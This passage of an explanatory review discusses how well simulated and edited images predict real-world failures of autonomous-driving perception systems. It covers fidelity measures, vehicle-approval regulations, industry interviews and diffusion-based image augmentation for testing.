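Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem with a motion-capture system that located the car to within a millimetre. They also added two intermediate stages between simulation and reality, which help to show where a difference comes from:

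- In pure simulation, the car, the room and the sensor data are all virtual.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drives through the room, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car drives and its sensors record the real room, while software inserts virtual obstacles into the data.
- In the real test, the obstacles are real too.

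The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on about 180,000 real camera images. The other was modular and found obstacles by grouping the points from a depth sensor, without a neural network. Both had to stay in lane and avoid two obstacles in three settings: an easy layout, a harder one with an obstacle in a bend, and a different track in a second room. The table shows how many runs ended with a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

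| System and layout | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

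Pure simulation produced five failures and the real test produced seven, but none occurred in both. An engineer relying on the simulation would have tried to fix the end-to-end system for the hard layout, where it worked in the real test, and approved it for the second room, where it always failed.

For the end-to-end system, the intermediate stages suggest that the simulated images caused the failures. On the hard layout, the system still failed all five runs when it controlled a real car, but it succeeded when most of the image came from the real camera. The failures in simulation were therefore spurious, and the simulated car's physics did not cause them.

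Lambertenghi and colleagues checked the modular system more directly by bypassing its perception module and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard layout, so the four real-world failures had come from perception. Because this system used depth data, its failures show that simulated distance measurements can also contain too little noise.

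Mixed reality matched the real test impressively well, but it takes the room, the light and the camera noise from the real world, so it cannot test a street the car has not visited. The experiments used a small car on indoor tracks, and the researchers say their simulator's limited realism may have enlarged the differences. They expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators.

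### Household objects and car cabins

Some researchers compare general weaknesses, instead of individual runs, between simulation and the real world. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that renders 3D objects with different backgrounds, angles, sizes and textures and records where an image classifier fails. The team tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network found a coffee mug harder to recognise against cluttered backgrounds, and replacing objects' textures with animal skins cut accuracy on previously correct images by 90 to 95%. Leclerc and colleagues conclude from physical checks that the weaknesses they found also cause failures in the real world.

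A general weakness found in simulation can recur in the real world even when the results for individual objects do not. Before varying anything, the researchers rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. The classifier recognised the rendered bowl in 17.5% of images and the mug in 13.4%, compared with 84% and 42% for ImageNet photographs. The lemon did better when rendered, at 100% compared with 76% for photographs. Each class had only one 3D model, so an unusual bowl could explain a low score. Clutter may well make real mugs harder to recognise too, but the error rate for the rendered mug can't be used to estimate the rate for real mugs.

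The most recent of these comparisons comes from *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, which presents ISU-Test. ISU-Test renders scenes of a car's cabin and searches for those that a vision-language model describes incorrectly. The model has to report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and whether there is a suitcase on the back seat.

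The researchers, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, rebuilt 53 of these scenes in a real car. Three people posed as drivers, and the props included a baby seat, a phone, a drinks can and a doll as the baby. Rebuilding the scenes took up to six hours. By majority vote, three annotators judged that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendering. A BMW prototype then assessed each image three times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer for each of 12 features.

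The answers for the rendered and the real image agreed in 89% of comparisons. Disagreement was only 2% for features such as the driver's gender and emotion. Problems were common with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a black seat belt on a black shirt. Restyling the rendered images to look more like the real ones raised agreement by 2.6%.

The 89% is not the share of failures that recurred. The 53 scenes were a random sample of failing and passing tests, and the agreement rate counts a feature that the system got right in both images just like one it got wrong in both. Suppose the system made errors on 6% of the features in each kind of image, and the two sets of errors were unrelated. The answers would agree with probability

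0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.887,

or about 89%, although only 6% of the errors in rendered images would recur in the real ones. The actual errors were probably more closely related than this, but the agreement rate does not show by how much.

A cabin is also easier to reproduce than a road because it has a fixed camera and few objects. The researchers adjusted the renderer to that camera's exposure and chose features partly because people could recreate them. The result supports testing cabin monitoring with rendered images, but it is weak evidence about whether failures in simulated road scenes, such as missing a cyclist in low sun, would recur on real roads.

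### Why the shares are not comparable

| Study | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 5 of 8 | Unsafe track runs of two cases that were unsafe in simulation |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | 0 of 5 | Simulated failures on one layout that recurred in the real test |
| ISU-Test | 89% | Answers about single features that agreed, whether right or wrong |

Ranking these results would not show which simulator is more realistic. At GoMentum, timing made the cases difficult, and a lidar-based system can have trouble with the same timing in simulation and in the real world. On the small car's hard layout, the outcome depended on the camera images. The five simulated failures there also came from one network on one layout, so they amount to a single finding.

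The share of simulated failures that recur also depends on which tests researchers choose. Fremont and colleagues picked unsafe cases they could stage, and other failures might have recurred more or less often. The share also depends on how strict the comparison is. A broken distance rule recurs more easily than the same collision at the same place, and a yes-or-no answer about a suitcase matches half the time by chance if both answers are equally likely.

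A high recurrence rate would also not show how many real failures a simulator misses. To estimate that, researchers need real-world tests chosen without regard to the simulated results. Lambertenghi and colleagues come closest, since they ran the same layouts in simulation and in the real world regardless of the outcome. Pure simulation reproduced none of their seven real failures.

None of these studies counted how many of its errors on simulated roads a camera-based detector repeated in matching photographs of real roads. The search algorithms by Kim and colleagues could find such photographs if the labels record the conditions that caused the errors.

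## How is the difference between simulated and real images measured?

Restaging a simulated failure on a track or in a real car shows whether it recurs, but teams have time to rebuild only a few scenes. A fidelity measure takes less work because it uses existing images. It compares a simulated image with a photograph of the same scene and expresses the difference as a number. People can also judge realism, as the viewers of the LanEvil++ lane images did, but they may overlook a difference that changes a network's output.

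*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four measures of the difference between simulated and real images. They compare the pixels that enter the network, the values inside it, its output, and the part of the output that matters for safety. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth, which compares the image regions that drive the output. All except the pixel measure depend on the network being tested, so the same simulator can be adequate for one detector and inadequate for another.

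### Pixels

As before, R(s) is the image that the simulator renders from a description s, and I(s) is the set of all photographs that fit s. The simulated image has input fidelity if

there is a photograph x in I(s) with d_in(R(s), x) ≤ ε_in,

where d_in is a distance between two images and ε_in is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The simplest distance is the average difference in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255.

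This average can be smaller for a dangerous error than for a harmless one. In a grey image of 1242 × 375 pixels, a pedestrian might cover 20 × 50 = 1,000 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. If a simulator leaves her out and the road behind her differs from her clothes by 100 grey levels, the average difference is about 0.2. If another simulator draws her correctly but makes every pixel 5 levels too bright, the average is 5, more than 20 times larger.

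Perceptual distances are designed to avoid this. A common one, LPIPS, feeds both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. But Safaei and colleagues cite research in which perceptual scores correlated poorly with how useful the images were for a later task.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the system under test will produce similar outputs for the two images. Cheng and colleagues give a condition that does guarantee this. Suppose the network's output changes by less than ε_out whenever an image changes by less than ε_r. If the simulated image is closer than ε_r to a photograph, the two outputs differ by less than ε_out. For many networks ε_r is very small, while even a photorealistic rendering differs from a photograph in most of its pixels.

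No one has every image in I(s), so testers search a finite collection of photographs. The nearest photograph in the collection can't be closer to the simulated image than the nearest one in I(s), so the measured distance may be too large but never too small. A simulated image that passes therefore has a close real match, but one that fails may also have a match that is missing from the collection.

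### Internal features and outputs

A network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which computes many intermediate values. Latent-feature fidelity requires these values to be close for the simulated image and the photograph in every layer the tester selects. The comparison includes values that hardly affect the network's output, so unrealistic simulated trees can make the distance between the two sets of values large even if trees don't affect the steering angle. Thousands of values can also match while the few that determine the steering angle differ.

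Output fidelity ignores everything inside the network F. It requires that

there is a photograph x in I(s) with d_out(F(R(s)), F(x)) ≤ ε_out.

For a steering network, d_out could be the difference between two steering angles. This measure misleads when the network produces the same output for different reasons. In an example by Safaei and colleagues, a system steers 20 degrees to the left in both images, but it reacts to a pedestrian in the photograph and to a road sign in the simulated image. If a tester removed the sign from the simulation, the simulated car might drive straight on, but this would not predict the real car's behavior.

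The definition has another weakness when I(s) is large, because a single matching photograph is enough to give a simulated image output fidelity. Suppose a detector finds a cyclist in 99% of the photographs that fit a description and misses her in 1%. A simulated image then has output fidelity whether the detector finds her or misses her, although a miss is a poor guide to the detector's usual behaviour. Both teams avoid this problem in their experiments by pairing each simulated image with one particular photograph.

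### Differences that matter for safety

Output fidelity treats all errors alike, including a missed car 200 metres away in slow traffic. Safety-aware fidelity counts only the errors that could cause harm. For an emergency-braking system, Cheng and colleagues use a description with a nearby car, a distant car and rain:

1. They translate the network's output back into the terms of the description, which gives "nearby car: found or missed" and "distant car: found or missed". Rain stays as it was, since the network doesn't report it.
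2. They keep only the entries where an error would be dangerous, in this case the nearby car.
3. They compare these entries for the simulated image and the photograph.

If the network misses the nearby car in both images, the simulated image passes because it reproduces the dangerous error. The simulated image fails if the network misses both cars in the photograph but only the distant one in the simulation.

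The researchers tried this with 90 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset and three detectors. They made altered versions of each photograph, one in the style of CARLA and two with ControlNet, an image generator that preserved either the edges or the depth of the original. They treated any object above a certain size in the image as relevant to safety, and counted a disagreement each time a detector found such an object in only one image of a pair. They then tested 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness adjustments on the altered images. The table shows the total disagreements for the best and worst combinations.

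| Detector | CARLA style | ControlNet, edges | ControlNet, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

Faster R-CNN is the only detector for which the three generators' ranges do not overlap. For FCOS, the two ControlNet ranges overlap slightly, and for SSD300, the order of the first two generators depends on the settings. The best settings also differ between detectors. In the CARLA style, FCOS did best with the highest contrast and SSD300 with the lowest, so calibrating images for one detector can make them worse for another.

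The best settings produced 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and scored them on the same 90 pairs, so the gain on new scenes could be smaller. The altered images also took their layout from the photographs, so the low counts in the first column do not show that scenes built in CARLA would match as closely.

An object's size in the image is a rough proxy for the danger it poses, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a lorry 2.5 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres looks as wide as a child half a metre wide at 8 metres.

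### The regions behind a decision

To detect a right answer given for the wrong reason, Safaei and colleagues compare the decisive features, the parts of each image that drive the network's output. They find them with a counterfactual explainer, a program that looks for the smallest change to an image that would alter the output:

1. The program masks part of the image and fills the gap with plausible content from a trained model.
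2. It searches for the smallest mask that changes the network's output.
3. It repeats the search with different random seeds and averages the masks into a map.
4. After doing this separately for the photograph and the simulated image, it reduces both maps to 16 × 16 cells and calculates the mean squared difference between them.

If the values in the maps run from 0 to 1, and the maps disagree completely in 16 of the 256 cells and agree in all the others, the distance is 16/256, or about 0.063.

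The photographs came from KITTI and the simulated images from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five KITTI drives frame by frame with the same camera path, light and weather. This gave 2,126 pairs. The researchers used 1,701 for calibration and held back 425 for testing. They examined three systems: a network that outputs a steering angle, and two parts of the YOLOP network, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks the lane lines. They left all three unchanged throughout.

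Similar outputs for the two images in a pair are weak evidence that the network used the same parts of both. A strong link would give a rank correlation near −1 between the similarity of the outputs and the distance between the maps of decisive regions. On the held-out pairs, the correlation was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and +0.13 for lane lines. The measurement may explain part of this weakness. The explainer's results vary with its random seeds and the output scores were close together, and both noise and a narrow range of scores weaken a correlation.

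The researchers then trained a second network to adjust an image generator's random seed and guidance settings, as well as contrast, brightness and blur. The training rewarded similarity in images, outputs and decisive regions together. The table compares the adjusted images with the original Virtual KITTI 2 images on the held-out pairs. For reference, its last column gives the distance that 90% of the calibration pairs stayed below.

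| System | Image similarity | Output similarity | Decisive-region distance | Distance for 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.208 | +0.178 | −0.064 | 0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.187 | +0.208 | −0.025 | 0.570 |
| Lane lines | +0.165 | +0.319 | −0.008 | 0.582 |

Images and outputs became clearly more similar. The decisive regions became only slightly more similar for the two YOLOP systems, with distances falling by about 4% and 1% of the yardstick. The steering result is better, but the average distance must have started at 0.064 or more to fall by 0.064. Either the held-out pairs had larger distances than the calibration pairs, or a few of them improved a great deal.

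Safaei and colleagues also use the 90% distance as a pass mark, so nine out of ten calibration pairs pass however poor the simulator is. For the drivable area, a pair can pass with a distance equivalent to total disagreement in 145 of the 256 cells. Pairs of real photographs of the same scene would set a better pass mark, an option the paper mentions.

The paper's most striking example comes from a single pair of images. Adjusting the simulated image only to match outputs for the drivable area cut the output error by 74% but increased the distance between the decisive regions by 16%. When the adjustment also aimed to match the decisive regions, the output error was the same, but the distance was still 7% greater than before any adjustment. The example shows that matching the outputs more closely can make the reasons for them differ more, but not how often this happens.

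The measure is suited to simulated copies of recorded scenes. If a tester moves a pedestrian or adds fog, there is no real photograph of the new scene to compare with the simulation. For altered scenes, Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure only to check whether the system keeps relying on similar evidence as the simulation changes.

### One perfect image

All five definitions start from a simulated image and ask whether a photograph matches it. Written for a whole test set, the requirement is

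for every simulated image y, there is a photograph x with d(y, x) ≤ ε.

Cheng and colleagues call their definitions one-sided for this reason. A simulator that reproduced one photograph pixel for pixel, and could draw nothing else, would score perfectly on every measure. To rule this out, the definition also needs the opposite direction:

for every photograph x, there is a simulated image y with d(x, y) ≤ ε.

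The first requirement concerns realism and the second concerns coverage. Real test sets meet both only partly, so researchers who evaluate image generators report two shares:

precision = simulated images close to at least one photograph / all simulated images

recall = photographs close to at least one simulated image / all photographs

These measures have the same names as the detector scores used earlier, but they describe sets of images. In the usual version, a trained network first turns each image into a list of features. The cutoff for "close" is then the distance from an image to, say, its third-nearest neighbour in its own set, instead of a fixed ε.

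In a set of 1,000 photographs of cyclists at crossings, 50 have the low sun shining into the camera. A simulator that matches everything except the glare has a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%. Another randomises light and textures so widely that it matches every photograph, but 80% of its images resemble none of them, so its precision is 20% and its recall is 100%. A simulator that produces a single image, matching only one photograph, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.1%. Low precision raises the risk that tests report spurious failures, while low recall raises the risk that they miss real ones.

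A simulator with high recall can still leave out the conditions that account for most of the detector's misses. Suppose the detector misses the cyclist in 40% of the 50 photographs with glare and in 1% of the other 950. That is 20 misses with glare and about 10 without, so the simulator with 95% recall leaves out glare, the condition behind about two thirds of the misses. The photographs are also only a sample of I(s), so a condition that nobody has photographed cannot lower the recall.

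A single score for the whole set loses the distinction between realism and coverage. The widely used Fréchet inception distance compares the averages and the spread of the image features. For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

(μ_real − μ_sim)² + (σ_real − σ_sim)².

If the photographs have a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a simulator with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 100, and so does one with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. The first lacks the darkest and brightest scenes, while the second is too bright and may need only one setting changed.

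Both research teams name the step from single images to whole distributions as future work.

### What approval authorities ask for

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation as evidence for a vehicle's approval has to convince an authority that the simulation is credible. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. Annex III of the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, devotes a part to virtual tools. It requires the manufacturer to:

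- describe the tools, their assumptions and their known limits
- justify the level of fidelity, and explain why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
- check the code and find the parameters that affect the results most
- compare simulated with real results in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the vehicle will operate
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where needed

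The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the documents and may also carry out physical tests.

The regulation allows a manufacturer to validate camera, radar and lidar models either on their own or together with the model of the environment. It requires only "one or more" of several kinds of validation, so the manufacturer does not have to check the sensor models separately. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for fidelity. When analysing the simulation, the manufacturer defines how closely it must match reality, and then has to show that the tools achieve this.

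One metric it suggests is the detection rate, an output measure that can mislead in a similar way. If a detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in the photographs and 95 of 100 in the matching simulated images, the rates are identical. But the five it misses in the photographs may all be among those it finds in the simulated images. Comparing the results pair by pair, as Cheng and colleagues did, would reveal this.

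The regulation also requires the simulated data to reflect the vehicle's operating conditions sufficiently. The validation scenarios should be good enough that the tools perform the same way outside them. A manufacturer can use physics to support this for the positions and speeds of cars, but evidence from other images may not apply to the look of a wet windscreen or an unusual vehicle.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the part on virtual tools unchanged.

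The United Nations has related rules for other kinds of system. According to *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024), UN Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to show how well their simulation correlates with reality. The regulation covers systems that drive by themselves but can ask a driver to take over. A UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

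A new UN regulation for fully automated driving, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). On 30 July, the UN notified the countries that are party to the underlying agreement (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

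According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text relies less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring of vehicles on the road. A sister text for countries outside that agreement requires manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A guidance document is meant to explain what evidence would satisfy both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as a draft, with a revision due in September 2026.

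### What testers in industry report

When rules leave the threshold to the manufacturer, it depends largely on the judgement of the manufacturer's engineers. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for about an hour each. All nine develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium.

The participants found perception particularly difficult to test because so many conditions affect it and its errors carry over into planning and control. Two of them said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are resource-intensive or hard to reproduce in simulation. Another said that even assessing the realism of images and lidar data is hard. A fourth warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic, as can those found by active search when it exploits a rendering error.

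They regarded a simulator's fidelity as dependent on what is being tested. A simulator can be good enough to test whether a car plans a safe lane change but unsuitable for testing whether its camera detects the vehicle in the next lane. Similarly, the EU requires manufacturers to justify the difference from reality for each test objective, and Cheng and colleagues found that the best image settings depend on the detector.

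One participant described a gap that comparing images would not reveal. Engineers often shrink and convert a network so that it runs on the vehicle's computer, and the converted network may behave differently from the one they developed. In that case, F differs between the test and the road even if every simulated image is perfect.

The participants knew of no established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough. Some relied on coverage figures and requirements set in advance, and two said they partly rely on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear. Seven of the nine came from the researchers' own contacts, and all described their work from memory, so the study can't show how common these views are in the industry.

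## Can edited, reconstructed or generated images supply the missing variation?

A fidelity measure can show that a simulator's images lack glare or muddy cars, but someone still has to add these details. Modelling each one by hand is slow, so researchers also take appearance from photographs. They edit recorded images, repaint simulator images, rebuild recorded drives in 3D, or train a network to generate new images from a description.

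All four approaches can produce images that an ordinary simulator cannot, but the labels may no longer match the images. For example, a network that redraws an image may remove a cyclist who is still in the label.

### Weather added to photographs

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, altered driving images to test steering networks, and looked for images that activated as many of a network's neurons as possible. An altered image has no recorded correct answer. According to Chakra, Tian and colleagues therefore used metamorphic relations, rules about how a system's outputs for two related inputs should compare. A simple one for steering is

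|F(x) − F(T(x))| ≤ ε,

where x is a photograph, T(x) is the same photograph with rain added, and ε is a tolerance. If the network steers 3 degrees to the left on the dry road and 12 degrees in the rain, it breaks the rule for ε = 5. At least one of the two angles must then be wrong, provided that rain doesn't change the correct angle. On a slippery road it might.

The older tools edited images by fixed rules, such as shifting or rotating them. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to learn the appearance of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. In a GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic images. Tests with DeepRoad's images revealed thousands of inconsistencies in three steering networks from Udacity, an online-course company. Chakra reports that *DeepRoad* criticised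 earlier tools because an apparent driving error might come from an unrealistic image. The same doubt applies to DeepRoad's own count, which measures how often the networks' outputs changed but not how many of the images were believable.

A network that learns weather this way has no snowy photograph of the same street to copy. A common remedy is to train a second network, H, that reverses the first, G, and to require that

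H(G(x)) ≈ x.

This is called cycle consistency. If H can recover the original, that is meant to show that G preserved the content. But if G turns every left-hand bend into a right-hand one and H turns it back, the recovered image is perfect even though every steering label for G(x) is wrong. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (2024) notes more generally that such training constraints give no explicit guarantee and can fail when the images contain dissimilar objects.

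Physics can make an edit more dependable. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* adds haze to photographs taken with a stereo camera, whose two views show how far away each object is. In the usual model of haze, an object of brightness J at distance d appears with brightness

J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where A is the brightness of the haze and β is its density. Take a dark coat with a brightness of 40, haze of brightness 200 and β = 0.03 per metre. The coat appears at about 112 when the pedestrian is 20 metres away and at about 192 when she is 100 metres away. An edit that brightened the whole image equally would miss this difference.

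The edit doesn't move any objects, so every bounding box remains correct. But at 100 metres the coat differs from the haze by only 8 grey levels out of 255, so it is debatable whether a detector that misses the pedestrian has made an error. More worryingly, some person detectors in the study became drastically worse after changes that people can barely see.

### Objects pasted into photographs

Weather edits leave the list of objects unchanged. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, changed the photograph and its label together. Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. Their images came from Cityscapes, a dataset in which people have assigned every pixel to a category such as "road" or "car", work that took more than 90 minutes per image. To add a car, their program does the following:

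1. It picks a photograph with a road in it, and an unobstructed car from another photograph.
2. It checks that the vanishing points, where parallel lines such as lane markings appear to meet, lie in the same quarter of both images. This makes it more likely that the car will have the right perspective.
3. It checks that the lower left corner of the car would be on the road, and that the car's median brightness is within about 2% of that of the area it would cover.
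4. It pastes the car at the same pixel coordinates as in its original photograph, so the size needs no adjustment.
5. It writes "car" into the label for exactly those pixels.

The program can add people in the same way and can also repaint cars. Woodlief and colleagues produced 50,000 images of each kind and ran five leading networks on all 150,000. They counted an inconsistency when the share of correctly classified pixels fell by at least 1 percentage point compared with the original photograph. This happened 1,210 times, or about once in 620 results. Added cars caused 877 of the inconsistencies, added people caused 280 and repainted cars caused 53. In one case, an added person hid part of a bus and the network labelled the bus as a train.

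The measure is more likely to detect errors that cover a large area. At the Cityscapes resolution of 2048 × 1024, 1% of the image is about 21,000 pixels. An added person could be as little as 50 pixels tall, covering about 1,000 pixels, so a network could miss the person completely without producing an inconsistency. The 280 cases therefore probably reflect missed pedestrians less than large objects that the networks misread once a person stood in front of them.

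The three researchers also inspected the images behind every drop of 5 points or more, and a tenth of the smaller ones. They counted an image as a false positive if any of them judged it impossible in the real world. The false-positive rate for the smaller drops was 11% to 43%, depending on the network, while for the larger drops it was 47% to 75% in four of the five networks. Larger drops were therefore less reliable evidence of failure for those four networks, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that engineers examine large drops first. Some pasted cars were too small for their surroundings, stood on top of a pedestrian or cast no shadow, and some repainted cars had blue brake lights.

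Woodlief and colleagues tried to filter out such images automatically with a network trained on more than 48,000 real and edited pictures. It learned to tell real pictures from edited ones, but it couldn't separate plausible edits from implausible ones because nobody had labeled the edited pictures by plausibility.

### One car for two sensors

A pasted photograph of a car can't be turned to face another way, and it has no matching lidar points. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) inserts 3D models instead, to test systems that combine camera and lidar. The tool finds the road surface in a recorded lidar scan, chooses a free position and a heading for the car, and renders it with the real camera's settings. It then traces the laser beams that would hit the car and removes the recorded points behind the car. A neural network adjusts the car's colours to match the photograph. The tool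 derives the car's label from the position it chose.

To check that the lidar and camera data were consistent, the researchers projected each inserted car's lidar box onto the image and measured its overlap with the image box. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.82. It was 0.30 when they copied cars from other recordings into the same kinds of places, mainly because a copied image of a car keeps its original viewing angle.

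The tool has 1,674 car models, compared with 25 in the main version of CARLA. In the earlier illustration, where the detector fails on 0.2% of car bodies, the chance that a library contains none of them would fall from 95% to about 3.5%. However, Gao and colleagues removed uncommon vehicles such as racing cars from the library, which makes the images more typical but also excludes some of the cars a detector is most likely to fail on.

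Retraining on the edited images raised average precision by 24% on average. For each of the five systems, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 test cases, added 200 to the training data and measured the gain on the other 800. This shows that the systems learned to handle inserted cars, but not how much they improved on real ones.

The mixed-reality tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues used insertion in a closed loop, with virtual obstacles in the live camera image of a small car. Each pixel is a blend,

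α · virtual + (1 − α) · real,

where α is 1 on the obstacle and 0 elsewhere. For the depth sensor, the software keeps whichever of the two surfaces is nearer. The blend has no such rule, so a virtual box behind a real one would be hidden in the depth data but painted over the real box in the camera image. A tester can avoid this by keeping the space in front of each virtual obstacle clear.

### Repainting a simulator's images

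An edited photograph keeps the layout of the recording, apart from the inserted object. To combine new layouts with new appearances, researchers can start from a simulator image and have a diffusion model repaint it. Such a model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise n,

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n,

where a is 1 for a clean image and 0 for pure noise. The network receives x and learns to estimate n. To create an image, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text such as "a desert road". A different starting noise gives a different desert.

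Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of doing this:

- Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road, which the simulator identifies exactly, and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted image and cleans it again, so that the old road and the new surroundings fit together better. A map of the edges in the original image helps to keep the road's shape.

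The researchers then filter the results. A separate network marks the road in the original and in the new image, and a program scores the similarity of the two shapes from 0 to 1. It discards any image that scores below 0.9. In a survey with 108 pairs of images, people agreed on whether the road had stayed the same in 87. Their verdicts compare with the filter's as follows:

| | People: same road | People: changed road |
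|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error rate of 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. Testers see only the images that the filter accepts, and among those the error rate is 3 of 51, or about 6%. The filter missed 3 of the 23 images in which the road had changed and rejected a quarter of the good images.

Repainting an image with the diffusion model takes 0.9 to 2.2 seconds, and consecutive frames can look completely different. For driving tests, the researchers therefore trained a smaller network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model, using 2,000 pairs of images. The smaller network takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthens a test by only 2%. Its output is steadier between frames but less varied, because a network of this type usually gives one output for each input, whereas the diffusion model can generate many different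 night scenes for the same stretch of road.

### Six hundred failures

The researchers tested four lane-keeping networks in the Udacity simulator, using nine conditions and three repainting methods, for 108 runs. The cars left the lane or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 failures under the simulator's own weather and times of day. The table divides the 600 failures by method, with 36 runs each.

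| Method | Images rejected by the filter | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

Instruction editing produced more than two thirds of the failures, but respondents to a second survey found its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the driving networks. Their filter would not prevent this, because it checks only the shape of the road. The other two methods found far fewer failures, but those failures are more credible.

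Repainting scenes as dust storms, forests or nights, which were unlike the training images, led to 363 failures. Repainting them as sunny, summer or afternoon scenes, which were similar to the training images, still led to 69. Some of these 69 may come from the repainting itself. Repainting a scene in the condition it already had would help test this. If the car then failed where it had passed before, a change of condition couldn't be the reason.

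The improvement from retraining is easier to interpret because the researchers measured it on unedited simulator images. After retraining on repainted images, the networks made 35% fewer errors on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82% fewer in fog. So the repainted images helped the networks handle ordinary simulator images, however many of the 600 failures were spurious.

Baresi and colleagues also tested InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and lidar, in ten CARLA scenarios. It had no collisions and ran no red lights without repainting, but had 3 collisions and ran 25 red lights with it. In these tests, the method also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights, and the filter compared the shape of each.

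The inpainting step doesn't change a traffic light's pixels, but the fast network redraws the entire image and could change the light's colour. A comparison of shapes wouldn't detect that, because a light has the same shape whether it is red or green. If the colour did change, InterFuser may have driven through lights that no longer looked red. An engineer could check whether this happened by looking at the 25 lights.

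Preserving objects also limits what the test can vary. If the mask protects every pedestrian, the edited images show the simulator's original pedestrians against new scenery. This helps find detectors that make errors because of the background, but it adds no new coats, umbrellas or car bodies. The lighting can also become inconsistent, because plain inpainting leaves the preserved daytime road unchanged in a night scene.

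### From the camera back to the simulator

*Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) translates images in the opposite direction. The vehicles learn to drive entirely in simulation. On the real track, a diffusion model makes each camera image resemble the simulator before the driving network receives it.

Translating real images into simulated ones is easier than the reverse because many real images can map to the same simple one. A creased, shiny tablecloth and a flat one both become the simulator's plain green floor. In the other direction, the model has to generate creases that are absent from the input. In the researchers' comparison, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between input and output was 0.25 from real to simulated and 0.60 from simulated to real.

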